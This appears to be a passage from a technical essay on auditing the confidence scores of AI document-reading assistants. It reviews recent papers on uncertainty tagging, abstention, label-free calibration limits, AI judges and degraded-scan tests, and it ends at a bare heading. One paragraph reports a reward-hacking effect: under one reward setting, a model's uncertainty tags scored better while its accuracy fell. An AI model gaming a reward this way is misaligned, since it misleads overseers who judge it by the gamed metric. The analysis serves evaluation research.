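In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to reading blurred pages. Their model transcribes everything, including its guesses, and puts tags around text it rates as unreliable. They score the tags with F1, which combines precision (the share of tagged text that was wrong) and recall (the share of wrong text that was tagged). The trained model reached an F1 of 0.685 without losing transcription accuracy.

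Paper Notes' machine-written summary of *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* describes two training stages. The first teaches the tagging format. A base model transcribes damaged images, software compares the output with the true text, and the model's own errors are tagged in the training data. Without this stage, F1 was about 0.01.

The second stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward for a transcription is

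$$R = \max\bigl\{0,\; (1-e) + \lambda\,\eta\,e\,F\bigr\}$$

where $e$ is the error rate, $F$ is the score for tag placement, and $\eta$ halves the credit for tags if the output is much longer or shorter than the true text. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9.

Setting $\lambda$ below 1 ensures that errors lower the reward even when they are tagged. A transcription with 10% errors, all correctly tagged, scores $0.90 + 0.09 = 0.99$, while a flawless one scores 1.00. If $\lambda$ were 1, both would score 1.00, and the model could add errors and tag them without penalty. Something similar happened when the researchers tried $\lambda = 1$. F1 rose to 0.811 but word accuracy dropped from 0.839 to 0.767, so an auditor who looked only at the quality of the tags would have preferred the less accurate system.

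Paper Notes gives a word-level recall of 0.620, so 38% of the wrong words carried no tag. Combined with the F1, this recall implies a precision of about 0.77. Tagging words where the same base model's entropy was high gave an F1 of 0.410, and comparing five models gave 0.491. Claude Opus 4, the best of the general models from 2025, reached 0.205, though it had not been trained to use tags this way.

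The test images were book pages with artificial blur, noise and obstructions. Whether a word should be tagged depends on the model, so a blurred word that the model correctly guesses from context should carry no tag. That makes sense for prose, but a reader can't infer a blurred digit in an invoice number from its context.

*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model on degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, including training it to refuse to answer where the text is unreadable. Both methods require the text of the undamaged page during training.

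### Rewarding the decision to abstain

Penalising wrong answers discourages guessing but can lead to needless abstention. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to balance these two effects in question answering over retrieved text passages. An earlier method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. CalibraRL varies these rewards with the model's confidence and with how answerable the question seems.

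For an answer with label $y$ and mean token probability $c$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{answer}} = 2y - 1 - 0.5\,(c-y)^2$$

A wrong answer receives a reward of −1.45 at confidence 0.95 and −1.08 at confidence 0.40. A correct answer receives 1.00 and 0.82 at the same confidence levels. Because the reward for a wrong answer is never above −1, the model can't get a positive reward for an error by lowering its confidence.

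The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. Training samples a group of responses and counts the correct ones, $K$, and the wrong ones, $W$, leaving out abstentions. Starting from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely, these counts give a probability distribution for the model's true accuracy $p$ on that question, called a Beta distribution. The reward is

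$$r_{\text{abstain}} = 0.5\,(2q - 1), \qquad q = \Pr(p < 0.5 \mid K, W)$$

The reward for abstaining is 0.44 if one of six attempts was right ($q$ = 0.94), −0.44 if five were right ($q$ = 0.06), and zero if there are no attempts to judge from.

Zhang and colleagues trained two text models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested them on three question-answering datasets. Averaged over the datasets, precision (the share of given answers that were right) was 68.7% for Llama and 65.2% for Qwen, compared with 64.6% and 60.3% under TruthRL. ECE fell by an average of 30.8% relative to the untrained models.

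For Llama, much of the gain in precision came from answering less. The published metrics are enough to work out how the responses to Natural Questions, a set of factual search queries, were divided:

| Llama on Natural Questions | TruthRL | CalibraRL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 33.7% | 26.5% |
| Wrong answers | 19.4% | 12.1% |
| Abstentions | 46.9% | 61.4% |

CalibraRL avoided about seven wrong answers per hundred questions and gave up about seven correct ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm an error does compared with the work of a manual check. The paper's "truthfulness" metric counts every abstention as a success, so the more cautious model scores higher even when its abstentions are needless. Qwen did better, with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones on two of the three datasets.

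The fall in ECE is also ambiguous, because Zhang and colleagues compute it only on answered questions, and the trained model answers a different selection. Some of the improvement may come from no longer answering questions on which the model was badly overconfident, which is useful to an operator but not the same as giving better confidence scores to the same answers.

### Variational training

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, changed how the model learns its weights without changing the reward. Variational training finds a mean and a variance for each weight instead of a single value, so the system can draw many slightly different versions of the model and compare their answers. They drew 64 versions. To decide whether to abstain, they took the mean probability of the leading answer and subtracted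 its standard deviation, so answers on which the versions disagreed scored lower.

They measured coverage at a selective risk of 1%, the largest share of questions a system can answer while getting at most 1% of those answers wrong. Variational training raised this from 32.2% to 37.1% for their largest model on questions about general photographs. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.6% and 78.9%, and ECE fell from 0.039 to 0.018.

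Their results also show why ECE alone is a poor guide to choosing a system. On a test of reasoning about pairs of images, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.031 with variational training and 0.016 with dropout, an alternative that randomly switches off parts of the network. But at a 1% risk, the variational version could answer 23.4% of the questions and the dropout version only 16.0%. The variational version is therefore the better choice for an operator who can tolerate very few errors, despite its worse ECE.

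The models chose from a fixed list of 3,129 answers, which is a very different task from copying an arbitrary reference number from a scan. An outsider also can't add variational training to someone else's model. Variational training matters to the audit mainly because an operator might cite it to support its scores.

### From the labelled benchmark to the deployed system

The gains from training a model to express doubt carry over unevenly to new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, wrong answers slightly outnumbered correct ones. By their measure of effective reliability, the model would have done better to abstain on every question. Bani-Harouni et al. had more success with unseen tasks, but neither study used documents. If an operator supplies a strong benchmark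 result for the model inside its assistant, an auditor can't tell from that result whether the gains will carry over to a set of insurance claims.

Setting the threshold is another difficulty. Wieczorek and colleagues chose theirs using the test labels, which is a common way to compare methods fairly, but they acknowledge it as a weakness. Their 37.1% is therefore the coverage someone could get if they already knew where the errors were. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, and the error rate on its own documents may be well above 1%.

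The assistant may not use the score that the training improved. For example, a model trained to state calibrated confidence may be used in a product that records mean token probability instead, or one that asks for confidence with a different prompt. Better training also does not recover a page that the retriever left out.

An operator also cannot tell from the scores alone whether the training worked. Suppose mean confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.80 after the operator installs the new model. The same logged scores could occur with 80% accuracy, in which case average confidence now matches accuracy, or with 95% accuracy, in which case staff check many correct answers unnecessarily.

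## What theory says unlabelled answers can reveal

In the 1,000-question example, the tolerable system and the bad one produced identical logs. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) generalises this into a theorem that no method can guarantee a good estimate of ECE without labels, however many answers it analyses. The theorem holds with a smaller constant than Wang gives, but Wang concludes more from it than it supports.

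### The proof, on the 1,000-question log

Let $\eta(p)$ be the share of answers with confidence $p$ that are correct. The calibration gap is $\Delta(p) = \eta(p) - p$, and ECE is the average size of this gap. An estimator $V$ is any rule that turns the inputs, the scores and other signals from the model into a guess at the ECE. Wang's theorem states that

$$\sup_{\Delta \in \mathcal{F}(L)} \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|V - \mathrm{ECE}(\Delta)\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{\min(L, 1)}{2}$$

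The left-hand side is the estimator's worst-case expected error. The set $\mathcal{F}(L)$ contains the gaps that change by at most $L$ times the change in confidence, which rules out sudden jumps between neighbouring scores. If $L$ is at least 1, the theorem implies that the worst-case error is at least 0.5, while ECE ranges from 0 to 1.

The proof compares two worlds that produce the same unlabelled log, with 800 answers at confidence 0.95 and 200 at 0.60. In the first world, 760 of the 800 and 120 of the 200 are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated and ECE is 0. In the second, every answer is wrong, and ECE is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88$. The estimator receives only the log, so it returns the same guess $v$ in both worlds. Its errors, $|v - 0|$ and $|v - 0.88|$, add up to at least 0.88, so at least one of them is 0.44 or more. Adding randomness doesn't help, because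 the guesses then follow the same distribution in both worlds.

The argument isn't specific to ECE. AUROC is 1 if the 800 high-confidence answers are all right and the other 200 all wrong, and 0 if the reverse is true. The log is consistent with both cases, so it can't show whether the assistant is less confident when it is wrong.

### The constant in the theorem

Wang's proof uses a different pair of worlds. In one, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0 at every confidence level. In the other, for $L \ge 1$, accuracy exceeds confidence by 1 at every level, so answers with confidence 0.95 would have to be right 195% of the time. This second world can exist only if every confidence score is zero. The longer proof in Wang's appendix applies the gap of 1 only at confidence levels near the model's overall accuracy, and has the same problem there.

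Using the case where every answer is wrong repairs the proof. The gap is then $-p$, which changes exactly as fast as confidence does, so this case meets the theorem's conditions whenever $L \ge 1$. The bound of 0.44 is also the best possible for this log. No set of labels could give an ECE above 0.88, so an estimator that always guesses 0.44 is never off by more than 0.44.

The constant depends on the log. ECE equals mean confidence if every answer is wrong, and one minus mean confidence if every answer is right. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the worst-case error is always at least 0.25, and it reaches Wang's 0.5 only when every score is exactly 0 or 1. The 7-billion-parameter model that answered questions about photographs comes very close, with a mean confidence of 0.999.

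The same reasoning applies to less extreme pairs of worlds, so it still matters to an auditor who finds the all-wrong world too far-fetched. The tolerable system had an ECE of 0.04 and the bad one 0.20, so any label-free estimate is off by at least 0.08 for one of them. A corollary in Wang states that, for every value $\delta$, any given estimator misjudges some world with an ECE of $\delta$ by at least $\delta/2$. That is too strong, since a rule that always returns $\delta$ is exactly right in every such world. The proof supports the weaker claim that the estimator must be off by at least $\delta/2$ either when ECE is 0 or when it is $\delta$.

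Using the model's own answers as the labels marks every answer correct, so ECE equals one minus mean confidence, which is 0.12 for this log. Wang states in another corollary that ECE is always 0 in this case, which is incorrect. Either value would be useless because it depends only on the confidence scores.

### Identification

Data identify a quantity if only one value of it is compatible with both the data and the assumptions. The log identifies coverage but not ECE, which could be anything from 0 to 0.88. Unlike sampling error, this range does not shrink as the sample grows, even to a million answers, if the mix of scores stays the same.

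Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, considers what unlabelled probabilities can refute. For a single yes-or-no question whose answer isn't settled in advance, they can't refute any claim about calibration. Whatever probabilities a system states, each outcome could be decided by a coin weighted to match, which would make the system perfectly calibrated. When questions are logically linked, contradictory answers can prove that the system is at least somewhat miscalibrated. But perfectly consistent answers can still have nothing to do with the truth, so Kato reads a clean result as "not refuted" rather than "calibrated".

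More access to the model doesn't remove the problem. Wang applies the theorem to repeated samples, written reasoning and anything else computed from the model. Under a separate theorem, access to the weights helps only if it narrows the possible gaps to a family with a few unknown parameters. Even then, someone has to estimate those parameters from labelled answers.

### Worst case and "zero information"

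The theorem is a worst-case bound, so it rules out a guarantee across every conceivable system. An estimator without that guarantee could still be accurate for most deployed systems. Wang's description of the theorem as showing that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information about calibration" is therefore too strong. If earlier audits had found that a certain pattern of scores usually went with an ECE below 0.10, the same pattern in a new log would be informative, though not conclusive.

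In Wang's own experiments, three language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.95. Confidence was less clearly related to the size of the calibration gap, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.53, two of the three not statistically significant. Wang concludes that confidence indicates whether an answer is right but not how far the confidence is from actual accuracy.

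The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The tests compare bands of confidence rather than individual answers, and there seem to have been very few bands. Several results across the benchmarks have a correlation of −0.50 and a p-value of 0.67, which is what a test on three data points gives. A test that small could detect only the most extreme relationship, so the lack of significance is little evidence against one. All of the questions were text-only, and none involved reading a document.

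### How an assumption restores information

An auditor can estimate accuracy from unlabelled answers by assuming something about how confidence scores relate to it. The simplest assumption is that the scores are calibrated. The estimated accuracy on the log is then the mean confidence, 88%, but the same assumption sets the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0, so it can't be used to audit calibration.

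More useful assumptions are based on the relationship between confidence and accuracy in older, labelled data. Suppose someone checked last year's batch of 1,000 answers by hand and found the tolerable pattern of 90% accuracy at confidence 0.95 and 60% at 0.60. This year's batch has no labels, and the scores have shifted to 700 answers at 0.95 and 300 at 0.60.

If accuracy at each confidence level has stayed the same, accuracy on the new batch is $0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 81\%$.

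A different assumption is that errors have become more or less frequent but otherwise look the same, so that right answers get high scores as often as before, and so do wrong ones. In the old batch, 720 of the 840 right answers had the high score (85.7%), as did 80 of the 160 wrong ones (50%). If $a$ is the new accuracy, then

$$0.857\,a + 0.5\,(1 - a) = 0.70$$

which gives $a = 0.56$.

| What the auditor assumes has stayed the same | Accuracy | ECE |
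|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at each confidence level | 81% | 0.035 |
| How scores are distributed among right answers and among wrong ones | 56% | 0.285 |

The labelled old batch and the unlabelled new batch are the same in both rows, so whether the system looks slightly overconfident or badly broken depends only on the choice of assumption.

The general forms of these two assumptions are known as covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input doesn't. Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) constructs an example in which the same data fit both assumptions, and proves that the two give different error rates for every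 classifier, so any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

The method in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) reweights labelled examples from the old setting to match the new label frequencies. Under label shift, its estimate of calibration error approaches the true value as the data grow. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) contains a similar proof for error rates, which lets label frequencies change differently in each group. An auditor could treat each supplier as a group, provided that the classifier's true- and false-positive rates for each supplier are the same as in the old data.

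Garg and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the error rate on new data, using a score threshold set on labelled old data. The threshold is chosen so that the share of old answers scoring below it equals their error rate. If 16% of the old answers were wrong, the threshold is the score that 16% of them fall below. The share of new answers below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. On a range of image-classification benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method relies on an easily missed assumption, that the old threshold fits the new data, and Garg and colleagues point out that the method must fail on some kinds of change.

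For example, a supplier might redesign its invoice so that a subtotal sits where the total used to be, and the assistant might read the subtotal clearly and confidently every time. All three methods would miss this change. Accuracy at a confidence of 0.95 would collapse, wrong answers would score higher than they used to, and few answers would fall below any threshold.

Some of the necessary assumptions can't be checked against the available data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) considers a situation much like an operator's, where only some of the old cases have labels and the new cases come from a different population. It proves that the model's error on the new cases can be identified under standard assumptions, but the observed data can't directly test two of these and can only partly test a third. An auditor would have to defend them with other knowledge, such as whether the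 forms, the scanner or the model version has changed. The finding then takes the form "if accuracy at each score has held, ECE is about 0.035", and a reader who doubts that condition has no reason to accept the estimate.

### AI judges that can read the page

Wang extends the theorem to a second AI model that judges the first one's answers. Wang argues that if the judge sees only the inputs and the answers, its worst-case error is at least 0.5, regardless of how capable it is or how many answers it evaluates.

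The theorem can't be right as stated for document reading, because it holds the inputs fixed while letting the correct answers vary, and the page usually determines the correct answer. If the page shows a total of 1,284.50, that total is correct in every world containing that page. The two-world argument therefore applies to an auditor who has the log without the documents, or who has the documents but can't interpret them. If it applied to every auditor, it would also prove that hand-checking is impossible, since a person checking an answer by hand sees only the page and the answer.

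A judge that can read the documents adds evidence from outside the log, but that evidence may be unreliable. Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. Among the 800 high-confidence answers, it would approve 87.5% for the tolerable system and 72.5% for the bad one, so the two are easy to tell apart. A weaker judge might also approve 95% of right answers but reject only 20% of wrong ones, because it misreads the same blurred digits as the assistant. It would approve 90.5% for the bad system. An auditor who sees an approval rate of about 90% and doesn't know how good the judge is can't tell which system produced it.

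Consistent verdicts don't establish reliability either. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) had people judge whether each of 900 sets of video frames contained enough evidence to answer a question, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to do the same. Its verdicts were fairly consistent when the question was repeated, but they matched the human ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.63. A current model would probably do better at checking a number against an invoice, which is a different task, but an auditor would still need evidence of that.

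Statistical work on AI judges also suggests that a judge can reduce the number of labels an auditor needs, but not to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that raw verdicts give systematically biased estimates, and that corrected comparisons between two models can produce the wrong ranking with high confidence if the correction fits one model better than the other. The corrections also rely on human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a human-labelled set to adjust for the judge's mistakes, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates on a small labelled sample before applying the judge to a large unlabelled one.

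### When the documents change without restriction

Operators often have labelled data from elsewhere, such as the vendor's test set or a pilot at another office, and an unlimited supply of new unlabelled documents. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, these aren't enough to determine the assistant's accuracy on the new documents. Even someone with complete knowledge of both could determine it only under assumptions that fix how likely each label is for each new input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so without further assumptions, estimating accuracy on new data is as hard as solving the task itself.

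Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for classifiers that indicate uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels. For example, a classifier of scanned mail might return "invoice or credit note" for an unclear page. Each label has a threshold for inclusion in the set, and the aim is for the set to contain the true label for, say, 90% of the documents of every type.

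Suppose some pages in the new mail look nothing like the credit notes in the old labelled data. They might all be delivery slips, or some might be credit notes in an unfamiliar layout. The images are the same in both cases, so any rule that works without labels treats them the same way. To meet the target in the second case, the rule has to add "credit note" to the label sets for enough of these pages, and those additions are unnecessary in the first case. Han and colleagues prove that every label-free rule that meets the target in both cases must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them. A classifier can always meet the target by returning every label for every page, but this is about as unhelpful as an assistant that always abstains.

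The result is about these thresholds, not error rates, but the same information is missing in both cases. Unlabelled pages show what the new documents look like and may show that something has changed, but they don't show which of the new-looking pages the system gets wrong.

Han and colleagues list assumptions under which the result may not apply, including covariate shift, label shift and a known limit on how much more common any kind of case can become. Each assumption rules out some of the possibilities that are consistent with the data. In their experiments on images and human movement, which made no such assumption, the thresholds set on old data did not indicate in advance how well they would work on new data. The target was to include the right label 90% of the time. On corrupted photographs, using separate thresholds raised the rate for the worst class from 39% to 67%. On human movements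 from a different dataset and sensor, the same approach included the right label only 49% of the time overall and almost never for the worst class.

### What happened to a score outside its home data

In the video study, Ben-Ami and colleagues trained a probe on a video model's internal activity, and its confidence score transferred to new data. The probe estimated the probability that the video so far contained the evidence needed to answer a question, which is different from the probability that the answer is right. A model can answer confidently about an object's colour before the object appears, or get the colour wrong after it appears. For a document assistant, the closest equivalent is a score for whether the retriever found the right page.

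On three evaluations within its training domain, the probe's ECE was 0.104, 0.144 and 0.139. When Ben-Ami and colleagues applied a probe trained on one dataset to an outside benchmark without adjustment, ECE was 0.808. The probe's mean score was 0.94, and it classed 99.3% of the video segments as ready to answer from, when only 13.1% were. At the original threshold, 13.8% of its classifications were correct.

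The ranking degraded much less. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on the outside benchmark.

The scores alone could not have revealed the problem. The ECE of 0.808 is the difference between the mean score of 0.939 and the true share of ready segments, 0.131. On a benchmark where 94% of the segments were ready, the same mean score would have been about right.

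Ben-Ami and colleagues explain why two standard repairs can't fix this without labels. The first estimates how common each label is in the new data, starting from how often the classifier predicts it. Here the classifier predicts "ready" almost every time, so that rate carries hardly any information, and the threshold that produces it is what needs repair. The second, temperature scaling, stretches or compresses all the scores without changing their order. If the cut-off is 0.5, every score stays on the same side of it, so no decision changes.

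Resetting the threshold with labels from eight of the new videos raised accuracy from 13.8% to 86.5%. The labels helped less than this gain suggests, because labelling every case "not ready" would have scored 86.9%. The reset stopped the probe from approving nearly everything, but most of the probe's remaining value was in its ranking. On test sets where the two labels were equally common, as in the data the probe was set up for, resetting the threshold made accuracy slightly worse. An operator would need to know how common each label is to decide whether to reset the threshold, and that again takes labels or outside knowledge.

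Business documents show a milder version of this failure. *VERDICT* tests a trained confidence model on fields extracted by Gemini 3 Flash. On the kinds of documents the model was trained on, its confidence scores for extracted values had an ECE of 0.031. On two unfamiliar collections, ECE rose to 0.193 for shareholder notices and 0.354 for registration forms for foreign agents. Unlike in the video study, the ranking also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.940 to 0.611 on the notices and 0.783 on the forms.

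The video probe was very overconfident, but much of the error on the registration forms seems to have been underconfidence. On those forms, the extractor got 86% of values right, compared with 60% on the familiar documents, but gave only 49% of values a confidence of 0.50 or more. An auditor therefore can't correct for unfamiliar documents by lowering every score by a standard amount.

The same framework also scores whether it has found the right place on the page for each value. On the new collections, those scores were poor at separating correct locations from incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.641 and 0.675. Further training on about 120 labelled fields from each collection raised the AUROCs to 0.905 and 0.829.

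## Tests with degraded scans and unanswerable questions

An auditor who can send documents to the assistant can go beyond the logged answers by damaging a page on purpose and checking how the confidence score changes. If the auditor covers every amount on an invoice, the assistant should not become more confident about the total. If it still gives a total with confidence 0.95, it has failed, whatever the true total is.

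Software testers call this metamorphic testing. When nobody knows a program's correct output, they change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then check whether it does. Here the input is the page and the output is the confidence score.

This doesn't conflict with Wang's theorem, which is about a fixed set of inputs. Here the auditor creates new inputs, and so knows how the assistant should respond to them. The results still don't provide labels for the original log.

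### Why damage should not raise confidence

Imagine an ideal reader that always picks the likeliest answer and reports its true probability. Given the original page, this reader could ignore the extra detail and give the answer it would have given from a blurred copy. It is therefore right at least as often with the original. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so its mean confidence can't be higher on the blurred copies. If $X$ is the original page, $X'$ is the damaged copy and $a$ stands for a possible answer, then

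$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \Pr(a \mid X')\Bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \Pr(a \mid X)\Bigr]$$

This holds on average but can fail for a single document. Suppose an invoice shows a total of 1,284.50 on the first page and 1,384.50 on the payment slip. A careful reader would be unsure which total to report, and would have good reason to become more confident if the payment slip were covered. A single rise in confidence is therefore a reason to check the page, while a rise in the average over hundreds of pages is evidence of a fault.

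Removing all the evidence gives a stricter test. The system should abstain when the page is blank, so the auditor knows the correct response as well as which way confidence should move.

### Making the paired pages

The auditor takes a sample of real pages and questions and makes several altered copies of each page. Some edits, such as blurring or darkening, affect the whole page and need no preparation. Covering the evidence for an answer, such as the total on an invoice, requires someone to find it on the clean page first, and that person could usually read the answer too. Covering therefore saves little work compared with labelling the correct answers, unless one set of boxes fits every invoice from the same supplier.

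The damage should come in grades, because light blur may leave the text perfectly readable, in which case confidence has no reason to fall. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, used five levels of each kind of damage, chosen in a pilot so that accuracy fell in roughly even steps:

| Damage | Levels, mildest first |
|---|---|
| Blur (standard deviation, as a share of the image's shorter side) | 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.2%, 6.4% |
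| JPEG compression (quality setting) | 20, 10, 6, 3, 1 |
| Grey rectangles (share of the image covered) | 20%, 35%, 65%, 80%, 95% |
| Noise (standard deviation, as a share of the brightness range) | 8%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% |

These levels are too coarse for a full page of print. On A4 paper, the mildest blur has a standard deviation of about 0.8 millimetres, roughly half the height of a lowercase letter in 10-point type, and would probably make most of the text unreadable. Someone auditing invoices would need to run a similar pilot with much finer steps.

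Each page also needs a control edit that changes the image but leaves the evidence intact. For example, if the test edit puts a grey box over the total, a good control puts a grey box over an empty margin. If confidence falls equally in both cases, the system is reacting to the box rather than to the missing total.

The auditor then sends every version through the operator's own system with the same question. Let $s_{i,k}$ be the confidence for document $i$ at severity $k$, where $k=0$ is the original and an abstention counts as zero. Two statistics summarise the results:

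$$V_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[s_{i,k} > s_{i,0} + \varepsilon\bigr] \qquad D_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(s_{i,0} - s_{i,k}\bigr)$$

$V_k$ is the violation rate, the share of documents on which damage raised confidence, and $D_k$ is the mean fall in confidence. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for ordinary variation between runs, which the auditor can measure by sending the same page twice. The auditor should compare both statistics with their values for the control edit.

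A system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 has a violation rate of zero, so a low violation rate is not enough to pass. The auditor needs a third number, the share of pages stripped of all evidence on which the system still answers with confidence above the operator's threshold. For a system that always reports 0.95, this share would be 100%.

The same statistics work for any signal the auditor can get, such as a probe's output or the share of words with an uncertainty tag. The auditor can apply the same principle with complementary yes/no questions, changing the question instead of the page.

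### One invoice in eight versions

Suppose an invoice lists goods at 1,070.42, tax at 214.08 and a total of 1,284.50. The operator accepts answers with confidence of at least 0.90, and the question is "What is the total?" The auditor sees these invented results:

| Version of the page | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,284.50 | 0.95 |
| Grey box over an empty margin (control) | 1,284.50 | 0.94 |
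| Light blur | 1,284.50 | 0.94 |
| Moderate blur | 1,234.50 | 0.93 |
| Heavy blur | 1,234.50 | 0.98 |
| Total covered | 1,284.50 | 0.93 |
| All amounts covered | 1,250.00 | 0.91 |
| Blank page | No total found | Abstains |

Heavy blur is a violation at a tolerance of 0.02, because confidence rose by 0.03. The result with only the total covered is less serious than it looks, because the goods and tax amounts are still visible and add up to 1,284.50, so the system may have worked out the answer legitimately. Business documents often repeat information, so an auditor who wants to remove the evidence has to remove every copy of it and anything that implies it.

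The worst result came from the page with all amounts covered. The system invented a total and gave it high enough confidence for it to enter the database. A blank-page test alone would have missed this, because the system abstained on the blank page.

Suppose the auditor repeats the test on 200 invoices. Confidence rises by more than 0.02 on 30 of them under heavy blur and on 8 under the control edit, so the violation rate is 15%, compared with a background rate of 4%. With all amounts covered, the assistant still answers with confidence above the threshold on 70 invoices, and the auditor can report these as failures without knowing the correct totals.

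Changed answers can also show that confidence is too high. Suppose moderate blur changes the answer on 40 of the 200 invoices, while mean confidence moves only from 0.94 to 0.93. Each invoice has one total, so at least one of the two answers is wrong in each of those 40 pairs. At most 90% of the 400 answers can then be right, but their mean confidence is 0.935, so the scores are too high by at least 3.5 percentage points on average. This illustrates Kato's point that contradictory answers can prove some miscalibration. The test doesn't show how many of the errors were on the original pages, which are the ones the operator cares about.

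### Two small models on damaged photographs

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, ran a similar experiment with labels, so the results show how well confidence followed accuracy. The images were 100 photographs of food rather than documents. Two open-weight models with about 2 billion parameters each, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, chose the name of the food in each photograph from four options. Ferdous degraded the photographs with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution, each at three severities. Including those for the clean photographs, the models made 3,800 predictions in total.

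Most kinds of damage had little effect on Qwen2-VL's accuracy, which was 99% on clean photographs and at least 87% under every kind of damage except low light. When Ferdous cut brightness to 15% and added noise, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Stated confidence fell by only 0.029, to 0.87, and mean token probability fell by 0.057. These changes were in the right direction but too small to be useful as a warning.

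Token probability was much better than stated confidence at identifying errors when the damage was milder. The headline comparison on clean photographs, with AUROCs of 0.92 for token probability and 0.49 for stated confidence, is weak evidence because only one of the 100 answers was wrong. Severe motion blur, severe loss of resolution and moderate low light each produced seven or eight errors. Under these conditions, token probability had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 and stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.61, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

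In severe low light, where there were 78 errors, token probability lost its advantage. Its AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.68 for stated confidence, and only the interval for stated confidence excluded chance. Ferdous concludes that token probability is the better signal in ordinary conditions but that neither signal is safe in severe low light.

SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42% in the same low light, and its token probabilities were no better than chance at finding the errors. The model produced a usable confidence number in only one of five pilot attempts, so its stated confidence couldn't be tested. An auditor may have the same problem with a small model inside a product.

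Temperature scaling fitted to clean photographs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. The model had been slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the correction raised its confidence scores, including on the dark images where it was mostly guessing. An operator who calibrates on clean PDFs and then receives faxes could have the same problem.

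### Cutting a video from 18 frames to 6

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested whether a confidence threshold that works on normal input still works when most of the video frames are removed. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first from up to 18 frames and then from 6. With up to 18 frames, accepting only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71 kept 63.7% of the answers and reduced the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%.

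| | 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Error rate at a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |

Video frames overlap a great deal, and removing 67% of them raised the error rate by only 3.8 percentage points. Mean stated confidence fell by a similar amount, 2.8 points. Ortiz compares the 67% cut in frames with the roughly 3% drop in confidence and concludes that the model cannot detect when it lacks evidence, but the table supports a milder conclusion. The threshold also worked as intended, since the system answered fewer questions and the error rate among accepted answers stayed about the same. With 191 and 161 accepted answers, though, the test could have missed a change of a few points in either direction.

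The paper's main example is also evidence against its conclusion. Given 18 frames, the model answered a question about two dogs correctly, with confidence 1.00. Given 6 frames, it answered incorrectly and its confidence fell to 0.70, just below the threshold, so the system would have abstained.

Token probabilities provide better evidence of a problem. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the mean probability of its chosen answer fell from 0.871 to 0.861. With only the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and the mean probability was 0.872. These accuracy losses are small, but the mean probability hardly changed.

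Lowering the JPEG quality of all the frames from 85 to 30, as a control, raised the error rate by only 0.6 points, so the model could handle a visible change in image quality that left the content intact.

The amount of damage to a scan is a poor guide to how far an assistant's confidence should fall. An invoice's total may still be readable when 60% of the page is blurred, while erasing a single digit of that total may make it impossible to recover.

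### Models' forecasts of their own decline

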